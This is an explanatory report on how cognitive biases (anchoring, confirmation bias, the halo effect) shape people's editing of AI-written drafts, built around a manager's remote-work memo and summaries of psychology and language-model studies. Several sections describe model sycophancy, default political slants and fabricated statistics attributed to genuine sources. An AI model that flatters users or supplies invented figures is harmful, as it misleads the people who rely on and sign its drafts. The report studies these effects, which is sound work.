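# How anchoring, confirmation bias and the halo effect shape the use of AI-written drafts

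## What it means to edit an AI-written draft, and the three biases involved

To edit an AI-written draft, a person asks a large language model for a text and then revises the result. A large language model is a program that generates text from statistical patterns it has learned from a very large body of writing. The text it produces is the draft, which the person can accept, edit or reject. Revising such a draft instead of writing from scratch is called post-editing. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, trace the practice to machine translation, where people have long revised machine output to get better translations faster. Drafts can contain slants and mistakes, which the person editing has to notice. Well before language models existed, psychologists described three biases that can weaken this kind of judgement: anchoring, confirmation bias and the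 halo effect.

Editing AI-written drafts is common. Kemp's *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* reports a Gallup survey in which 52% of US workers used AI in their jobs in the second quarter of 2026, and 51% of those users named writing and editing, more than any other use. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) found signs of help from a language model in almost 90% of the papers in the biomedical archive PMC by the end of 2025. Neither figure separates people who start from an AI draft from people who paste in their own text for correction, and many do the latter. According to Harvard's D3 research institute, writing made up 40% of work-related messages to ChatGPT as of June 2025, and about two-thirds of those writing messages concerned existing text. This report still counts a model's rewrite of a person's own paragraph as a draft, and the model's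 habits can enter through it too.

### From aim to signature

The work has six steps. A person forms an aim, writes a prompt (the instruction to the model), receives one or more drafts, chooses one, edits it and approves the result.

Suppose a manager at an insurance company has to advise her director on whether the claims department should keep its three remote days a week. She mildly favours keeping them. Using neutral wording, she asks an AI for a one-page memo on the question. It returns two drafts within seconds, both in favour, and she picks the one that reads better. The first three paragraphs cover resignations, commuting and morale, while the difficulty of training new staff remotely gets half a sentence near the end. The draft cites an industry survey for the claim that 41% of insurers saw fewer resignations after introducing remote days. The survey exists, but its figure is 14%.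 The manager shortens the opening, adds the department's name, tones down an adjective and sends the memo under her own name.

In 1981 Linda Flower and John Hayes described writing as planning, putting plans into words and reviewing, with writers moving back and forth among the three. Yukita, Miller and Mackenzie (2025), in *Human-AI Writing as Distributed Cognition*, argue that with a language model the sequence becomes plan, delegate, review, and the writer becomes an editorial decision maker. They worry that writers who delegate the wording lose a way of thinking, because people revise their plans while they look for words. With some newer tools, writers delegate even more. In *CoWriter* (2026), a system for co-authoring documents, a software agent leads the writing while the user steers and reviews.

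*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied people writing with an assistant that offered opinionated phrases whenever they paused. It drew on logs of 1,291 sessions and on interviews with 19 people over replays of their own sessions. Writers often began to weigh a suggestion before they had worked out their own ideas, and then built on it. They still felt in full control, because they could always edit the text. The study covers only suggestions at the cursor, but the same thing probably happens with a complete draft, which supplies far more ideas at once. The steps also repeat in practice. *MindCopilot* (2026) treats co-writing as a recurring decision in which people review a suggestion, accept part of it and edit later. The manager, too, could have gone back and changed her prompt.

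### What can be wrong with the draft

Model bias is a systematic tendency in a model's output, which can be toward a particular opinion, framing, stereotype, style or kind of error. You can't identify it from a single memo, because a tendency is systematic only if the results of many similar prompts lean the same way.

*IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) defines issue bias as a consistent tendency to express a particular stance on an issue. It distinguishes a default stance, which the model expresses when the prompt takes no side, from a distorted stance, where a user requests one side and the model consistently fails to supply it. It adds that some consistency is welcome, since hardly anyone wants a model to write in favour of racism. The remote-work memo looks like an example of a default stance.

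Current models differ in their default stances. Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026), in *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, gave six models writing tasks on 107 Swedish policy proposals, each in 77 formats such as speeches and opinion pieces. When the prompts were worded neutrally, OpenAI's model wrote balanced texts at least half the time on 77 of the 107 proposals, while xAI's Grok 4.3 wrote one-sided texts in support at least half the time on 50. On a scale from −2 (against) to +2 (for), texts about introducing a third legal gender averaged −0.46 from Grok and +0.83 from the other models. When the prompt named a side, the models took that side at least 97% of the time for negative prompts and between 83% and 93% of the time for positive ones. Another language model labelled the texts, and the check against human coders was unfinished, so small differences deserve little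 weight. Broadly, a user can usually override a default stance if she notices it.

Framing is harder to notice. It means selecting and emphasizing some aspects of an issue, such as a particular problem, cause or remedy, and it can change while the stance stays the same. A memo that opened with training new staff and still recommended three remote days would give the director a different idea of what the decision is about.

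A stereotype attaches a trait or role to a group. The memo would contain one if it described the employee who needs flexible hours as a mother when nothing in the prompt suggested it. *Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) describes earlier findings as mixed on whether gender bias passes from a writing assistant into the text people write with it.

The most visible problems in an AI-written draft are stylistic. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) compared 13 models with human text and found that the models used discourse markers such as "in conclusion" 5,048% more on average and bullet points 3,063% more, but used fewer semicolons and em dashes. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that models also differ from human writing in similar ways, in both Czech and English. A vague, generic sentence can be more than a matter of taste, because it leaves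 out the detail a reader would need to check it.

Factual errors belong here when they follow a pattern. The 41% is a single mistake, but the tendency to fill a gap with a specific and plausible figure is systematic. Such an error can be attributed to a genuine source, as it is in the memo. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* describes tests of Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025, in which web search cut the rate of wrong references on research questions from 38.6% to 7%. The rate of content that did not match its source was still 29.5% with search, down from 83.9%. An editor who only confirms that the survey exists will therefore miss mismatches between the draft and its source, which search is less effective at removing.

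### Why models have tendencies at all

Developers first train a model to predict text in a huge collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. In later stages, they train it on example answers and on people's preferences between answers. The model can pick up tendencies during pretraining or the later stages.

In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) ran a small experiment on metaphors to find where the sameness in model output comes from. They took a model that had only been pretrained and trained it on about a thousand example answers, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When they then asked for 100 metaphors about time, the model compared time to a river in 48% of them and did not pick up the sandwich metaphor. The model learned it only when the researchers repeated that example five to seven times. They conclude that the preference for certain ideas already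 exists after pretraining, and that later training mostly reveals and amplifies it.

*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) notes that people who rate answers tend to favour those to which the pretrained model already assigns a high probability, even when the answers are equally correct. Training on their ratings can therefore preserve a lean towards the conventional. The paper shows that the outputs of fine-tuned models sometimes vary too much instead of too little, depending on the model and the data. Raters also prefer answers that agree with them, which *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists among the causes of false output. This preference is one source of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the view the user appears to hold.

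If a model gives nearly everyone the same kind of memo on remote work, but managers' views on the subject vary widely, the memo has to be closer to some managers' views than to others'. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) makes this argument for any task on which people's values differ. It is less clear why a model favors a particular side. Röttger and colleagues found that the models they tested in late 2024 wrote more like Democratic than Republican voters on 20 US issues, but could not determine the cause. Training for a general aim, such as fairness or kindness, might produce that result without any political intent.

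*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves on statistical grounds that pretraining leads to some false statements even when the training text contains none. Arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, have no pattern to learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but most tests award points only for right answers, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains.

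### The three biases and where each can act

Anchoring occurs when a first value or version influences a later judgement more than the information it carries justifies. *Bias in the Loop* (2025), a study of how people evaluate AI suggestions, takes the idea from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Suppose the manager would have guessed 15% before she read the draft. A survey is evidence, so she is right to raise her estimate on seeing 41%. If she then decides that the number is worthless and still writes "about 30%", she has anchored. The same can happen with structure, when an editor improves each paragraph but never asks whether resignations should come first. Anchoring can affect the choice between drafts, because the first sets a standard for the next, and it can affect editing throughout.

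Confirmation bias is seeking, interpreting or accepting evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. It can act before any draft exists. If the manager had asked for a memo on the benefits of remote work, the slant would have come from her, and a sycophantic model would have strengthened it. The bias can also lead her to choose the draft that suits her and, while editing, to check the figures she dislikes but not the 41%.

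In the halo effect, an impression of one quality influences the judgement of another. A model's prose is usually fluent and free of spelling mistakes, and a manager may take that polish as a sign that someone has done the research. The effect requires a draft to read, so it arises when choosing, editing and signing off. In the example, she picked the draft that read better, but its readability was no evidence that its figures were correct.

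### Other reasons why a sentence stays as it was

Automation bias, which means following a machine's output instead of checking it oneself, overlaps with all three biases. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people accept something false, from errors of omission, in which they overlook a problem that the machine also missed. Accepting the 41% would be an error of commission, and overlooking the thin treatment of training would be an error of omission. Automation bias differs from the other three because it requires a machine, whereas a halo, for example, can also form around a colleague's well-written text.

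People also leave sentences alone to save effort, knowing the sentences might be wrong. If a check takes twenty minutes and little depends on the memo, that can be a sensible choice. And sometimes they are right to trust the draft. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, describes "calibrated reliance", in which the doctor forms hypotheses before consulting the system, treats its output as one piece of evidence and verifies any disagreement. In uncalibrated reliance, the output anchors the doctor's judgement, and the doctor defers to it when they disagree. Sánchez presents these as two ends of a continuum and does not claim to have observed them as types of doctor.

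In ordinary work, it is hard to tell which bias is behind a decision. Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, watched 14 programmers and labelled each action with the biases it seemed to show. They put the halo effect and automation bias in a single category, a preference for the suggester, which they saw in 12.6% of actions involving a language model. A category for choosing quick rewards despite later drawbacks was more frequent, at 19.3%. Of all the actions they judged biased, 40% fell into more than one category. The study covered code rather than prose, and the labels depend on the researchers' interpretation of behaviour, but an editor's motives are no easier to observe. Experiments can separate the biases better because they change one thing at a time.

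| Reason the 41% stays | What happens in the manager's case | What an experimenter can vary |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | She judges every other estimate by its distance from 41% | The starting figure, after telling editors that it carries no information |
| Confirmation bias | The figure supports the view she already held | Whether the figure fits or contradicts the editor's view |
| Halo effect | The smooth prose makes the figure look well researched | The polish of the text, with the same facts |
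| Automation bias | She lets the model's answer stand in for her own check | Whether editors see a model's answer at all, with the same survey at hand |
| Saving effort | She has doubts, but a check would take too long | The time available, or the reward for accuracy |
| Justified trust | The model's figures have held up whenever she checked them | The model's actual error rate |

### Two measurements

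Research on edited drafts tries to measure how much of a draft's slant remains in the final text and how many of its errors editors remove.

For tendency the measure is the retained share. Researchers give comparable people one of two drafts, A or B, that differ in some respect, and score both the drafts and the edited texts on the same scale:

retained share = (final A − final B) ÷ (draft A − draft B)

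Suppose a memo for remote work scores +1.5 and a memo against it scores −0.5, a difference of 2. After editing, the averages are +1.1 and +0.1, a difference of 1, so the retained share is 50%. Both groups ended up in favour, perhaps because most of the managers already were. If the drafts are assigned at random, prior views are about the same in the two groups, and the remaining difference comes from the drafts. Some editors may have found the arguments convincing, so the difference isn't necessarily due to bias.

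The measure for errors is the catch rate, the share of a draft's errors that a reviewer corrects before anyone uses the text. If 100 managers receive the memo with the 41% figure and 30 correct it, the catch rate is 30%. The catch rate doesn't count new mistakes the managers introduce or correct sentences they spoil. The two measures can also give different results for the same memo. A manager who looks up the survey and changes only the figure, from 41% to 14%, has caught the error but kept the slant.

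## How expectations shape the prompt and the reading of the reply

The manager at the insurance company already favoured remote days when she wrote her prompt, but she kept that view out of it. Other people write their expectations into the prompt, often without noticing, and then read the reply with the same expectations. The classic demonstration of this habit is a number puzzle that predates chatbots.

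### Wason's 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. To find the rule, the students wrote down more sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason told them whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, but the most common first guess was the narrower rule of numbers that go up by two. A student with that guess might try 8, 10, 12 and then 20, 22, 24, and would be told each time that the set fitted, because numbers that go up by two also increase.

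Only six students got the rule right on their first announcement. They had tried eight sets on average, including many that went against an idea they had written down. The 22 who first announced a wrong rule had tried fewer than four, and 15 of them had never tried a set that contradicted their ideas. Three students who were told their rule was wrong later announced it again in different words. *Failing to Falsify* (2026), which gives language models the same puzzle, reports that 21 students eventually found the rule.

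*Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (Klayman and Ha, 1987) suggests that the students need not have wanted to be proved right. They may have been using what the paper calls a positive test strategy, which means testing an idea on cases where you expect it to hold. This strategy can still refute an idea. If Wason's rule had been "consecutive even numbers", a student who believed in "numbers that go up by two" and tried 1, 3, 5 would have learned that the idea was wrong. But positive tests can't refute an idea if every case that fits it also fits the true rule, and Wason had designed his puzzle that way.

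Outside the laboratory, the strategy is often the more efficient one. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 insurers have unusually few resignations, and the manager suspects that these are the 100 that allow remote work. She is right about 60 of them, so there are 40 counterexamples among the 100 remote insurers and another 40 among the other 900. If she phones a remote insurer, she has a 40% chance of finding a counterexample, compared with 4.4% if she phones one of the others. More generally, when the number of suspected cases equals the number that really have the property, a positive test is (1 − b) ÷ b times as likely to find a counterexample as a negative test, where b is the share of all cases with the property. Here b is 10%, so the ratio is nine. The advantage disappears when half of all cases have the property, but Klayman and Ha argue that people mostly try to explain things that are rarer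 than that.

This is the main reply to those who call positive testing a bias, and it is a good one as long as the answer can be no. Klayman and Ha discuss experiments by the psychologists Snyder and Swann in which people who had to find out whether someone was an extrovert often asked what the person would do to liven up a party. Introverts and extroverts answer that question in much the same way, so the answer is not evidence of extroversion. Someone who suspects introversion and asks "Are you shy?" is also using a positive test, but the other person can say no.

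### How a belief gets into the prompt

Many requests for a draft resemble the party question. Some are leading questions, which assume their answer, such as "Why do remote days reduce resignations?" Others are one-sided requests, which name the side openly, such as "Write a memo on the benefits of remote days." Bruinsma and colleagues found that models usually take the side named in the prompt, so a memo written to such a prompt mostly reflects the request. That is fine if the user wants advocacy and remembers asking for it. She shows confirmation bias if she treats the memo as support for the view she put into the prompt.

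*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies with 9,906 participants, some of which measured how often people's beliefs shape their search terms. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics, such as caffeine and nuclear energy, and then wrote a search term to learn more about them. An assistant who did not know the hypothesis rated the direction of each term. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned toward one side. The direction of the terms correlated weakly with people's prior beliefs, at 0.13 to 0.24. The correlation was stronger, at 0.34, when 713 other people chose a food whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of that group reported trying to confirm what they already believed. Most people wrote fairly neutral search terms, and the rest seem to have been unaware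 that theirs were slanted.

To test how a slanted query affects the person who writes it, Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 774 people to read ChatGPT's answer to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". Afterwards, the two groups' beliefs about nuclear energy, petrol prices and crime differed by about half a standard deviation, so roughly 69% of one group scored above the other group's average. The answers had this effect even though they mentioned the opposing view. The model was GPT-3.5, which is now very old, and the participants only read its answers. Someone who edits a text and signs it might examine it more closely.

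A balanced query only slightly weakens the link between what people believe before and after a search. Leung and Urminsky had 751 people search Google for the health effects of caffeine, using either their own search term or one that covered both benefits and risks. A one-point difference in belief beforehand predicted a difference of 0.64 points afterwards among people who used their own term, and 0.55 points among those who used the balanced term. This may be reasonable, since a single search is modest evidence and people may have had good grounds for what they believed.

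A user can also ask a neutral question and add an opinion at the end. Sun and Kok (2024) tested this on four models, without human participants, in *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts*. They took questions with two possible answers and appended sentences written to imitate a bias. For confirmation bias, they added "I think the answer is (B)", followed by an invitation to disagree. For availability bias, the tendency to judge something more likely because an example comes easily to mind, one version cited a recent news article in support of a claim.

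On 300 questions about whether a sentence about sport was plausible, suggesting (B) lowered GPT-4's accuracy only from 82% to 81.3%, a difference of two answers, but lowered GPT-3.5's from 79.7% to 72.3%. The news article lowered GPT-4's accuracy by 1.3 percentage points and that of Vicuna, a small open model, by 10.1. On financial questions, the largest drop was for another small model, Mistral, whose accuracy fell from 74.6% to 51.9% when the user suggested (B) but barely changed when the user suggested (A). All four models are several generations old, and the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 suggests that this kind of hint affects stronger models less. But a user's opinion probably has more influence on a memo about remote days, because the memo, unlike these questions, has no correct answer.

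### When the model goes along

Sycophancy makes matters worse for a positive tester, because the user loses the chance of hearing "no". Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, turned Wason's puzzle into a conversation with a more recent model, GPT-5.1. The rule this time was three even numbers. The 557 participants saw 2, 4, 6, guessed the rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to be right. The chatbot then showed them another set that fitted the rule, and they guessed and rated again, for three rounds in all. Since the participants didn't choose the sets, any bias in the examples came from the chatbot, whose instructions differed between groups.

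| Sets the chatbot showed | Participants who found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random sets of even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| Sets chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| Sets chosen to fit the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| The model's own choice, with no instruction about it | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

The ordinary chatbot had much the same effect as the one instructed to confirm. In a fifth group, whose chatbot enthusiastically praised their thinking, 11.8% of participants found the rule, so flattery alone was not the main obstacle. The results on confidence are firmer than those on discovery, where the difference between the confirming and contradicting chatbots could be due to chance. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. The puzzle took about five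 minutes, and participants had nothing at stake.

Batista and Griffiths argue that a chatbot of this kind would mislead even a perfectly rational user with no confirmation bias. Suppose all the numbers lie between 1 and 100, and the user guesses that the rule is "even numbers that go up by two". The chatbot shows her 8, 10, 12. That is one of 48 sets that fit her guess, and one of 125,000 that fit the broader rule "three even numbers in any order, repeats included". If the chatbot had drawn the set at random from all those that fit the true rule, 8, 10, 12 would be about 2,600 times as likely under her guess as under the broader rule, and she should become almost certain of her guess. But if the chatbot picked the set because it matched her guess, it would have shown her 8, 10, 12 under either rule, and she has learned nothing about which is true. She is misled because she assumes the set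 was drawn at random. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, the share who favour each hypothesis stays the same, while each user becomes surer of her own.

The manager would be in this position if she mentioned her view and the model then supplied three surveys that found fewer resignations. All three could be genuine, but their agreement would still mean little if the model had left out a fourth that found no change.

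It is less clear that sycophancy raises confidence in everyday use. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people discussed everyday tasks, including writing, with an objective chatbot, a standard one or one of two sycophantic ones. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, with no significant difference between the four versions. Perhaps talking a question through makes people more confident whatever the chatbot's manner. The objective chatbot did, however, shift people away from the statement they were discussing, compared with the standard one. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices took a quiz before and after solving problems with a chatbot, and the less sycophantic version turned more of their wrong beliefs into neutral or correct ones.

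People can recognise sycophancy in a chatbot. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), ratings of highly sycophantic and less sycophantic chatbots differed by 2.3 standard deviations, a very large difference for an experiment of this kind. But recognising sycophancy may not be enough to resist it. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. That experiment concerned personal conflicts, where people have more invested in being right than they do in most office memos.

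Users also have a reason to keep the agreeable version. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, they rated the objective chatbot lower on respect than all the others. But chatbots seem to lose trust by openly opposing the user, not by being balanced. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), average trust was 5.49 for a balanced chatbot, 5.17 for one that reinforced the user's view and 4.56 for one that opposed it.

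### Accepting the passages that fit

A balanced draft can become slanted if the editor checks it unevenly. Suppose a draft on remote days makes five claims for them and five against, and one claim on each side is false. A manager who favours remote days checks 80% of the claims against them and 20% of the claims for them, and corrects every error she finds. On average, 0.2 errors per draft remain among the claims against remote days and 0.8 among the claims for them. Four out of five remaining errors therefore support her view, even though every edit improved the text.

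Checking a surprising claim more carefully can be sensible. Someone who has run a claims department for ten years has reason to doubt a figure that contradicts everything she has seen there. The extra checking is biased if her only objection to the figure is that she doesn't like it. She could ask herself whether she would have looked up the 41% if the draft had said that 41% of insurers had more resignations, not fewer.

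Leung and Urminsky cite a 1979 experiment in which people read mixed evidence on capital punishment and mostly acknowledged the evidence that supported their views. Their own results are more encouraging. They had 793 people ask a chatbot how age affects mental abilities, and some received a balanced answer. They then had a more positive view of ageing than those who got a narrower answer (3.98 against 3.40), so they did take in material they hadn't asked for. Both groups rated their answers as equally useful and relevant, which suggests that readers of the narrower answer didn't feel anything was missing. People probably feel less strongly about ageing and memory than about capital punishment, and a memo on their own working conditions may be closer to capital punishment in this respect.

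### What developers did when someone watched

Zhou and colleagues observed selective acceptance in ordinary work. One programmer got a faulty answer from ChatGPT while looking for a bug. When ChatGPT later gave him the right answer, he dismissed it as wrong too. Another accepted a suggested charting library because he already had it in mind.

To collect such cases, the researchers recorded hour-long sessions in which seven student and seven professional programmers thought aloud while working on their own projects. Each session ended with an interview about what the programmer had intended. The researchers divided the recordings into 2,013 actions, such as writing a prompt, reading code or adopting a suggestion. They and a psychologist had sorted 90 known biases into 15 categories. The researchers used these categories to label the actions and settled disagreements by discussion.

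They judged 48.8% of all actions to be biased. The share was 56.4% for the 808 actions that involved a language model, which implies 43.7% for the rest. (The paper's abstract mistakenly says that actions involving a language model made up 56.4% of all biased actions; the correct figure is 46.4%.) The category closest to confirmation bias, choosing or interpreting something to fit a prior belief, covered 77 of the 808 actions, or just under 10%.

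The difference between 56.4% and 43.7% doesn't show that language models make programmers more biased, because the programmers decided when to use a model. They may have done so when the work was unfamiliar or dull, which could lead to shortcuts with any tool. The harm done by the actions labelled as biased is also uncertain. Programmers later undid or discarded 29.8% of the biased actions involving a model and 29.5% of all actions involving one, so the label barely helps predict whether the work would last. The figure was somewhat higher, at 33.8%, for actions in the belief category. Undone work is an incomplete measure of harm, because bad code can stay in a project for years.

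Observation of this kind is good for showing that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory and what leads up to it, but it can't show what the man who had a charting library in mind would have done if he had been thinking of a different one. To find that out, an experimenter would have to give the same suggestion to people with opposite expectations and compare how many in each group accept it.

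### Asking for another draft

A user who dislikes a draft can get another with one click, and can repeat this until she is satisfied. Whether the final draft matches her view then depends largely on when she stops. Suppose each draft has an independent 30% chance of matching her view. The chance that at least one of n drafts matches is 1 − 0.7ⁿ, which is 51% for two drafts, 83% for five and 97% for ten. If she continues until one matches, she will need 3.3 drafts on average.

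The draft she ends up with is then no evidence for her view, because her method would have produced an agreeing draft sooner or later. Statisticians worry for the same reason about researchers who keep collecting data until the result looks significant. The number of drafts she rejected is more informative than the draft she kept. Four drafts in a row arguing against remote days might be a reason to reconsider, though they could also reflect model bias. But she signs only the fifth, and the director never learns about the other four.

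Drafts from the same model and prompt are not independent, because the model tends to repeat itself. Suppose that half of all prompts never produce a draft that agrees with the user, and the other half do so 60% of the time. The average is still 30%, but five tries produce an agreeing draft in only 49% of cases. Rewording the prompt between tries raises the chance of agreement. If the user adds a hint after each disappointment, and the chance rises from 30% to 50% and then to 70%, she has an almost 90% chance of getting a draft that agrees with her within three tries.

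A second query doesn't necessarily broaden people's views either. Leung and Urminsky asked half of 130 people to follow their search on caffeine with another one. Final beliefs tracked initial beliefs at least as closely after two searches (a correlation of 0.73) as after one (0.58).

Some reasons to regenerate a draft are harmless, such as excessive length or the wrong format. Zhou and colleagues observed a programmer who pasted in code from ChatGPT without reading it, found that it failed, and did the same with a second assistant until something ran without errors, seven minutes later. He was careless, but whether the program ran didn't depend on what he wanted. A writer who stops when the memo sounds right has no test that is independent of their wishes.

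## How a first draft anchors the person who edits it

Once the manager stops asking for new drafts and starts to edit, one draft becomes her starting point. She can change every word, but a different draft would probably have led her to a different memo. Part of that difference is legitimate, because a draft can teach her something, and only the rest can be anchoring. Psychologists first measured anchoring in numerical estimates.

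### The wheel of fortune

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, asked people to estimate the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. For each person, the researchers first spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100 and rigged to stop at 10 or 65. The person said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then gave an estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

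A common measure, the anchoring index, divides the difference between the two groups' estimates by the difference between their anchors:

anchoring index = (45 − 25) ÷ (65 − 10) = 20 ÷ 55 ≈ 0.36

An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. A spin of the wheel gives no information about the United Nations, so the whole 0.36 is bias. The retained share is the same calculation with drafts in place of anchors, but not all of it is necessarily bias, because most drafts contain some information.

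An anchor can also be a person's own unfinished work. Tversky and Kahneman gave high-school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the median answer was 2,250. Other students saw the same numbers in ascending order, and their median answer was 512. The correct answer is 40,320. Both groups probably multiplied the first few numbers and then adjusted upward too little. A writer who starts with a blank page may therefore also be anchored by the first paragraph she writes.

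Anchoring affects experts too. Plous's textbook chapter *Anchoring and Adjustment* describes a 1987 experiment in which Northcraft and Neale had estate agents spend 20 minutes inspecting a house in Tucson. Every agent received the same ten pages of information about the house and the neighbourhood, except for the asking price, which the researchers varied. Agents who saw a price of $119,900 valued the house at $114,204 on average, and those who saw $149,900 valued it at $128,754. Dividing the difference in valuations by the difference in asking prices gives an index of 0.49. Only one agent in ten listed the asking price among their top three considerations. The higher index does not show that the agents were more biased than the people in the wheel experiment, because an asking price is normally evidence of what a house is worth.

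Plous also reports that absurd anchors shift people's estimates. One team asked people whether the average temperature in San Francisco was above or below 558 degrees, and found that such questions moved estimates as much as plausible ones did. A figure in the manager's draft may therefore influence her own estimate even if she rejects it as ridiculous.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 results, puts the average effect at 0.825 standard deviations and finds that it stays large after correction for publication bias. The effect seems to be smaller, or absent, when the anchor is a random number or when people have an incentive to be accurate. These findings weaken the older claim that paying people for accuracy makes no difference, and suggest that in many experiments people treated the anchor as a hint. Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*,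 gives the example of asking someone whether Elvis was older or younger than 75 when he died. The listener might reasonably assume the questioner had a reason for choosing 75.

### Two explanations and what they predict for an editor

According to the insufficient adjustment model, people start at the anchor and, if it seems implausible, move away in steps until they reach a plausible value. Suppose the manager would find any figure between 10% and 25% plausible for the share of insurers with fewer resignations. Starting from the draft's 41%, she moves down and stops at 25%. Had the draft said 5%, she would have stopped at 10%. For a whole text, the model predicts that an editor stops when the memo becomes acceptable, even if she could make it much better, and that an editor in a hurry stays closer to the draft.

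The selective accessibility model explains anchoring through memory. People judge an anchor by considering whether it might be right, which brings supporting evidence to mind. When the manager reads that remote days reduce resignations, she remembers the two colleagues who would have left without them, but not the trainees who struggled at home. On this account, even the sentences she adds herself will tend to support the draft. Spending more time on the same memories won't help her much, but deliberately looking for contrary examples should.

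Neither explanation has strong support. FORRT's *The use of category and exemplar knowledge*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records a failed 2019 attempt to reproduce a key result of the selective accessibility model. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, regard that model as refuted and tested the insufficient adjustment model. In four preregistered studies with 898 participants, they found no evidence that time pressure strengthens anchoring.

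In the first of these studies, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers. Each river came with a hint, such as that its true length was below a certain number, and the number was either about twice or about half the true length. High hints produced estimates averaging 1,567 km longer than low hints did, for rivers of equal average length. A two-minute limit did not significantly increase this difference, but it was a weak test because both groups spent roughly nine seconds on each river. Most people in the hurried group answered only 12 to 17 of the 30 questions in about two minutes, while the others took about four and a half minutes to answer all 30. The hurried group didn't report feeling more pressure either. The other three studies used a better method, limiting the time for each question, but in two of them the anchoring effect itself was weak or missing.

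Results may differ when the anchors are words instead of numbers. In *Anchoring-and-Adjustment During Affect Inferences*, people read short scenarios and rated the main character's feelings. The anchors were descriptions, and time pressure strengthened their effect. Unlike someone guessing the length of a river, an editor can also use extra time to look up the survey. If editors with more time depart further from their drafts, it may just be because they learned more.

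### When it is right to move toward the draft

The main objection to calling it anchoring when an editor moves toward the draft is that good advice should move people. How far it should move them depends on how reliable it is.

Suppose the manager needs to say how many working days it takes to train a new claims handler remotely. Her own estimate, made before she read the draft, is 50. The draft says 70. Assume that neither she nor the model tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are unrelated. Her error variance, which is the average squared error over many such estimates, is 100, so she is typically off by about 10 days. The model's is 25, so it is typically off by about 5. The best combination weights each estimate by one divided by its error variance:

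weight on the model = (1/25) ÷ (1/25 + 1/100) = 0.8

best estimate = 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 70 = 66

The combined estimate of 66 has an error variance of 20, which is lower than that of either estimate she started with. She gives the draft too much weight only if she goes above 66, for example by writing 68. If she writes 60, she has given it too little.

A high retained share can therefore be entirely rational. If the draft had said 30, with the same reliability, her best answer would have been 34. The two drafts differ by 40 days and the two answers by 32, so the retained share is 80% without any bias. The index of 0.36 in the wheel experiment is less than half as large, but the rational weight there was zero, so the whole effect was bias.

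The best answer changes with the assumptions. If the manager and the model have both relied on the same trade articles, their errors will probably be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the best answer is 70, and her own estimate adds nothing. If the model is much worse than she thinks, with an error variance of 400, the best answer is 54. If she believes the variance is 25 and writes 66, she is then 12 days too high because she has misjudged the model's accuracy. Unlike an anchored editor, she would fully correct her answer if she learned the model's record.

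Editors rarely know a model's error variance, and many have not formed their own estimate before reading the draft. The benchmark is more useful to researchers, who can measure how reliable the advice is and calculate how much influence it should have had.

### An experiment on AI advice, and its critic

Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, build the distinction between reasonable and excessive influence into a formula. A person has to choose between two answers and has three sources of information: what she believed beforehand, the facts of the case and the AI's prediction. Each source favours one answer by some ratio, and a rational person multiplies the three ratios:

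final odds = (facts)^α × (AI's prediction)^β × (prior belief)^γ

For a rational person, all three exponents are 1. Anchoring on the AI means β is greater than 1, and confirmation bias means γ is greater than 1.

In the experiments, people predicted whether a student would pass a course. Suppose a participant has no prior opinion, and the student's record makes failing twice as likely as passing, but the AI predicts a pass. If the AI is right 60% of the time, its prediction favours passing by 1.5 to 1. The odds of a pass are then 0.5 × 1.5, or 0.75 to 1, so the participant should answer "fail". If β is 2, she squares the AI's ratio, gets odds of 1.125 to 1 and answers "pass".

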